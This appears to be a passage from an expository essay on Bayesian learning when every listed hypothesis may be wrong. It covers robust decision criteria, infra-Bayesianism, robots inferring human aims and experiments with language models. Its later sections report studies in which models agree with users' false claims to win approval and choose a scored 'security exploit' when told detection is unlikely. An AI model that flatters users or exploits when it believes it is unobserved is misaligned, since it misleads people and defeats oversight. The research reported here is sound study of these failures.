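The method with the lowest worst-case regret may mix processes from all of Φ. Vituri and Feder also study a learner who can only mix her own models, as an ordinary Bayesian does. In the coin example, this restriction raises her worst-case regret by about 0.3 bits in total, however long the sequence of tosses. If her models treat the tosses as independent but each toss depends on the one before, the increase is at most about 0.72 bits. The increase approaches this limit for a coin that almost always switches between heads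 and tails. The best independent model for that coin has a bias of a half and loses 1 bit on every toss. She does nearly as well as that model, while somebody who had noticed the pattern would lose almost nothing. For a coin that almost never switches, she does much better than the best independent model, because she soon learns to expect more of the same.

Φ must be specified in advance and must not be too rich. Vituri and Feder cite an example with infinitely many parameters in which the processes just outside Θ are much harder to learn than Θ itself.

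### Counting distant possibilities for less

None of these guarantees gives the learner a reason to be careful with her best model when she has to act on it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a way to choose when one suspects that every model on the list is wrong. Their decision maker has a set Q of models with some scientific or practical motivation. She also considers every other probability distribution p over the states, but only as a way to explore how her models might fail. In the most tractable version, the value of an act f is

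V(f) = min over p of { Eₚ[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of D(p‖q) }

The first term is the expected utility of the act if p is true. The second is a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of p from the nearest model. Since the formula takes the minimum of their sum, a distribution far from every model determines the value only if the act would do very badly under it. λ measures how much she trusts her models. If λ is infinite, she considers only the models in Q and judges each act by the worst of them. The smaller λ is, the more she fears that all of them are wrong.

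She does not have to search through every p, because the formula is equivalent to

V(f) = min over q in Q of { −λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)] }

Suppose you have two models of the sixth egg in Savage's omelet example. One gives it a 5 per cent chance of being rotten and the other 10 per cent. Breaking it into the bowl is worth 10 if it is good and 0 if it is rotten, while breaking it into the saucer is worth 9 if it is good and 7 if it is rotten. Both acts have a lower expected value under the 10 per cent model.

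| λ | Value of the bowl | Value of the saucer |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 9.00 | 8.80 |
| 50 | 8.91 | 8.80 |
| 10 | 8.41 | 8.78 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 8.51 |

The bowl scores highest if λ is above about 24, and the saucer scores highest if λ is lower. Throwing the egg away always scores less than the saucer. When λ is 10, the distribution that determines the bowl's value gives the egg a 0.23 probability of being rotten. Expected utility is then 7.68 and the penalty is 0.73, for a total of 8.41. A distribution in which the egg is certainly rotten would reduce expected utility to 0, but its penalty would be 23, so it doesn't affect the choice.

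Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the general form of the criterion from axioms about two kinds of preference. The first ranks one act above another only when every model, after an allowance for its possible error, supports the ranking, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second governs actual choice and has to rank every pair. An axiom of caution connects the two by requiring the decision maker to choose a certain outcome over an uncertain act unless the first preference favours the uncertain act. She still relies on her models a good deal. For example, if all of them make one event at least as probable as another, she will bet on the first.

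The theory does not determine λ, which describes her attitude. It also adds no new states. If every model in Q gives an event probability zero, any distribution that gives it positive probability has an infinite penalty. Fear of misspecification therefore does not protect her from events that all her models rule out or from states that nobody has described.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

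*Infra-Bayesianism* changes what counts as a hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that she and her collaborators developed the theory to analyse learning when one cannot assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. They borrowed from the theory of imprecise probability, which economists and decision theorists had used for other purposes. In its basic form, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set. It chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

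The agent in the earlier fair-coin example considered only 0.4 and 0.7 as the chance of heads, and kept accepting a losing bet that won 0.8 on tails and lost 1 on heads. She could instead assume that the chance of heads on each toss is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 and may change from toss to toss. This range includes the fair coin, although she has never singled it out. If she judges bets by their worst case, she refuses the losing bet, which is worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.46 when the chance of heads is 0.7. She accepts a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because it is worth at least 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

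A hypothesis can also describe one part of the world precisely and leave the rest unspecified. The hypothesis "each observation copies the action before it" is the set of all distributions with that property, however the actions are chosen. An agent can learn that it is true without a model of whatever chooses the actions, the model that joint AIXI lacked.

An agent who judges acts by their worst case needs a new version of Bayes' rule for learning, because otherwise it may abandon its own plans. The urn in Binmore's example holds ten red balls and twenty that are black or white in unknown proportion. Suppose somebody draws a ball and you win 1 unit if it is white. If it isn't, you are told only that, and have to bet on red or black for the same prize. The proportion of black balls, β, is between 0 and 2/3. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − β), which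 is 1/3 in the worst case. A plan to bet on black wins with probability β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 whatever β is, so it is the better plan by the worst-case criterion.

Now you hear that the ball is not white. If you apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of black may be 0, and you switch to red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe how it keeps a record of the value that each distribution gave to the possibilities now ruled out:

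(μ, b) → (μ restricted to what you observed, b + the value μ expected from everything else)

Here μ is a distribution and b is an offset that starts at zero. For the urn, the offset becomes 2/3 − β, the amount you expected to win from a white ball. Adding it to the two bets again gives 1/3 and 2/3 in the worst case, so you keep to your plan.

| Bet if the ball is not white | Worst case before the draw | Afterwards, by Bayes' rule | Afterwards, with the offset |
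|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

This consistency makes your choice between red and black depend on a prize that you can no longer win. If a white ball had paid nothing, the offset would be zero, and you should bet on red. Anyone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will object, but they then have to accept that a worst-case agent will sometimes break its own plans.

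The agent can also assign prior probabilities to several such hypotheses. It then averages their worst-case values instead of taking the lowest. If every set contains only one distribution, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated decisions with finitely many outcomes. They kept the calculation manageable by storing only the corners of each set. The agent had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents in an environment with uncertainty that it could not express as probabilities. It also did well in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. These are small tests of a theory meant for environments too complex to model.

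The theory only relaxes realizability. The truth no longer has to be a distribution on the list, but it must belong to one of the sets, and the agent still needs a fixed description of what it can observe and what each history is worth. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.2, outside the agent's set, the bet that was worth at least 0.2 loses 0.4 on average. The agent could widen the set to include 0.2, but would then refuse the bet even when the coin is fair. A set that allows anything to happen always contains the truth, much as a catch-all hypothesis covers whatever the other hypotheses omit, but the agent then values every act at its worst possible outcome.

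### Is worst-case choice too timid?

People who judge acts this way seem to assume that, whatever they do, the worst will happen. Things outside our control sometimes turn out well, and an agent that never allows for this will reject many good opportunities.

Part of the reply is that the worst case covers only what the agent's hypotheses allow, so how timid the agent is depends on how much it is willing to rule out. The agent with the coin accepted a bet she might lose, because her hypothesis ruled out a chance of heads below 0.4. The penalty in Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion has a similar effect, and the possibility of a certainly rotten egg did not influence the choice. Aryal and colleagues add that if the truth is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as the worst-case value, whereas a Bayesian may expect to gain from a bet that loses money on average.

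This reply is less convincing when the agent needs to experiment. Suppose the monopolist who charges 7 and sells 14 units a week admits that raising the price by 1 might lose her anything from 2 to 4 sales. Her set now contains the true demand curve. At a price of 6 she would take in between 96 and 108 a week, but at 7 she is sure of 98. If she chooses by the worst case, she stays at 7, because the worst case at 6 is lower and a trial would teach her nothing useful in that case. She could instead choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, measured in revenue. Staying at 7 could cost her up to 12.25 a week for as long as she is in business, while a week at 6 would cost her at most 2 more than a week at 7, so under this rule she should try 6.

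## Experiments with robots and language models

Most work on missing hypotheses is mathematical, but some researchers have built machines that try to detect them, or have tested language models for the errors the theory predicts. In an early example, a robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley, learned from people who pushed it while it carried a cup.

### A robot arm with a short list of aims

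Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observed that robots learning what a person wants used the person's input only to decide which of their hypotheses was right, and never to consider whether all of them were wrong. Suppose a robot carrying a cup can represent the cup's height above the table but not its distance from you. You push the arm away from your body, the cup happens to drop a little, and the robot infers that you want the cup closer to the table.

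Each hypothesis θ is a set of weights on features such as height, and it gives every path of the arm a cost. The robot assumes that people tend to choose cheap paths:

P(path | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the path under θ) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible path under θ)

β measures how reliably people choose low-cost paths. If β is zero, every path is equally likely, and if it is large, people nearly always take the one with the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues proposed inferring it together with θ. When no hypothesis on the list gives the observed path a low cost, low values of β become more probable. At those values, all the hypotheses make similar predictions, so the robot learns little about θ.

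An example with invented costs shows the difference. The robot considers two aims and three paths:

| Path | Cost if the aim is to stay near the table | Cost if the aim is to avoid the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Around the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Well away from the person | 0.5 | 1 |

A person who wants to keep the cup away from her body demonstrates the third path three times. With β fixed at 3 and even prior odds, the robot assigns a probability of 98 per cent to her wanting the cup near the table. If it instead gives β = 0 and β = 3 equal priors, it assigns 93 per cent to β = 0 and only 53 per cent to her wanting the cup near the table.

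Setting β to zero amounts to using a catch-all hypothesis that has a definite likelihood because it makes all paths equally probable. This does not answer Salmon's objection that nobody can know the likelihood of a catch-all. But like Laskey's straw models, the catch-all only has to fit better than the listed hypotheses when they fail.

The full calculation was too slow for a robot that must react during a push. The 2018 version therefore compares the actual push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

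estimated β = k / [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of a push. If you push the cup straight down, u and u* are almost equal and the estimate is high. If you push mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have lowered the cup just as far, so the estimate is low. The robot converts this estimate into a probability that you meant to correct a feature it can represent, and the lower that probability is, the less it learns from the push.

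To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or its angle. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at an unknown feature also changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

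In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot both when it used the new method and when it used a standard one that learned fully from every push. The robot carried the cup too high in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the features of its path were significantly closer to the desired ones under the new method (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the method can stop a robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot supply the missing feature.

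### A missing hypothesis or a clumsy person?

A person's path may fit every hypothesis badly because they want something the hypotheses leave out, or because they are bad at guiding a robot arm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues faced this problem when they extended the method to complete demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

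| What people tried to do | Was the feature on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct aim with high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β under every hypothesis |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred that aim with high β |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the correct aim from all 12 together |

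In the third case, the robot missed the error because a feature on its list happened to fit what people did for another reason. The fourth case is close to a false alarm. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so they looked clumsy. More demonstrations helped in both cases. With all 12 paths from the third case, β was lower than when people were following a feature on the robot's list, although avoiding the laptop was still the favoured explanation.

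Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing aim from a wrong model of how people act. In the example with three paths, the robot assigned a probability of 93 per cent to β being 0 when the person took the same unexplained path three times, and it would have assigned 91 per cent if she had taken each path once. An observer would notice the repetition and suspect a purpose, but β measures only how badly the paths fit the robot's hypotheses.

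The distinction affects what the robot should do next. It should ignore an accidental push, but it is of little use if it also ignores you when you keep moving the cup away from your body. The researchers suggested that a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every hypothesis. They also hoped that later robots would then switch to a richer set of hypotheses, but warned that a richer set makes errors harder to detect, because almost any single demonstration will fit some hypothesis in it.

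### Do language models confuse agreement with approval?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of Berk–Nash equilibrium to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users' mistakes. In its model, an agent can agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The agent believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who likes both responses, or neither.

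Let p be the true probability of approval for agreeing, q the true probability for correcting, and s the share of the time that the agent agrees. Its best-fitting hypothesis is then

θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above a half. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.9. An agent that always agrees infers that θ is 0.6, so it expects corrections to win approval only 40 per cent of the time and never tries one. An agent that always corrects infers that θ is 0.1 and carries on correcting. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, each response makes the other look better, and the agent keeps switching. The theory therefore predicts that the agent will reliably be honest only if q is above a half and p is below it. An agent that knew both probabilities would be honest whenever q was higher than p.

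Xu and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. The simulated user made false claims, such as that the Earth is flat. The researchers instructed the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by choosing AGREE or CORRECT, and to check past results to see what earned points. They ran ten sequences of 50 choices for each of 100 combinations of p and q, arranged in a grid. They showed the model only its last ten results and measured its behaviour over roughly the last ten choices. The models' weights never changed, so any learning came from the text in the prompt.

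The results broadly matched the four predicted patterns:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below half | Above half | Almost always corrected the user |
| Above half | Below half | Almost always agreed |
| Above half | Above half | Varied widely between runs, which often settled on agreeing |
| Below half | Below half | Switched most often |

This is good evidence about how these models behave in a simple game of rewards, but much weaker evidence about their beliefs. Xu and colleagues assume that training has left the models with a belief that confuses satisfaction with agreement, but they do not measure that belief.

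An agent without that confusion could behave in the same way if it kept separate estimates for the two responses, applied Laplace's rule of succession to the last ten results, and always picked the response with the higher estimate. After ten agreements with seven approvals, its estimate for agreeing is 8/12, or 0.67. It has no recent data on corrections, so its estimate for them is 0.5, and it keeps agreeing even if corrections would win approval 90 per cent of the time. If both responses usually fail, each failure makes the other response look better, so the agent switches often. Its hypothesis space includes the truth, so these problems come from its short memory and lack of experiments.

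One could distinguish the two explanations by showing a model those ten results and asking it how likely a correction is to win approval. An agent with the one-dimensional model and a uniform prior over θ should answer 0.33, and an agent with separate estimates should answer 0.5.

In a second experiment, the models were given beliefs in their instructions. They chose between a safe report worth 10 points and a security exploit worth 100 points, or −100 if they were caught. The exploit has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. Models told that the risk was under 10 per cent, and that they rarely updated this belief, chose the exploit nearly every time, even when the actual risk was 100 per cent. Models told that the risk was over 90 per cent almost never chose it, even when the actual risk was zero.

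The researchers conclude that developers should make AI systems safe by designing their hypothesis spaces so that dangerous actions can never look worthwhile. This would deliberately breach Cromwell's rule, and it could protect only against dangers the designers had foreseen. The experiment shows that these models will follow an instruction to hold a belief despite contrary evidence, but not that anyone can build such a belief into a model permanently.

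### Noticing a wrong model and proposing another

A language model can also help with the step that Bayes' rule leaves out, by suggesting hypotheses that nobody has listed. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in ten simulated settings, including the growth of animals and the spread of a disease. An agent could run up to ten experiments before predicting new results. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and OpenThinker. Much stronger models have since overtaken all of these.

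These agents often predicted better when the researchers withheld the scientific background. Some agents that knew the background made a strong assumption, for example that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of a grid, and did not revise it after further experiments. Letting GPT-4o write and fit explicit statistical models did not consistently help, partly because it favoured forms that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships. Gandhi and colleagues measured prediction errors, so their results do not show how often agents noticed a wrong assumption.

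*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the narrower task of inventing predictive checks. The language model receives a description of the data and the statistical model under test, and writes test statistics as short programs. Ordinary code then compares each statistic for the real data with its values in data simulated from the statistical model, and adjusts the results for the number of checks, because running many checks produces false alarms. Given a series of coin tosses and a statistical model that assumes independence, a language model might well propose counting the switches between heads and tails, which a Bayesian with only that statistical model would have no reason to do.

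*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, August 2026) describes a program that checks its models and searches for replacements. The program keeps a pool of candidate models, weights them by an approximation to Bayes' rule, and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best model predicts too badly, the program prompts a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests, for new candidates. It scores these on all the data so far and discards the weakest models in the pool.

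In one set of tests, the program had to find the laws governing simulated chemical reactions. It started with three measurements, nine standard laws and up to 12 suggestions from the language model, and could choose 22 more measurements. In one run, poor predictions triggered a search after the sixth and fifteenth measurements, and a law found in the second search sharply reduced the error. On average, the program needed fewer measurements to reach a given accuracy than a rival system that combined a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. It also did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, which was asked to predict results directly from the data.

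After 15 measurements, its results were uneven across three examples. It found the correct form of a simple law. For a more complicated reaction, it found the true law with three unnecessary factors attached. Its error of 0.033 was within the pass mark of 0.05, while the rival system's error was 0.750. For a third reaction, whose rate rises as a power of the concentration, it wrongly chose a law in which the rate levels off. Its error was 0.115, while the rival passed with an error of 0.018.

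Murphy also reports strong predictions on problems from BoxingGym, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the models. These results improve on those from 2025, but they do not show that newer language models notice their own wrong assumptions more often, because Murphy's program uses a numerical threshold to detect the failure and the language model only proposes replacements.

The rule for choosing experiments favours conditions under which the current models disagree, so it gives no reason to test conditions under which they all make the same wrong prediction. Under this rule, the monopolist who charged 7 would have had no reason to try another price.
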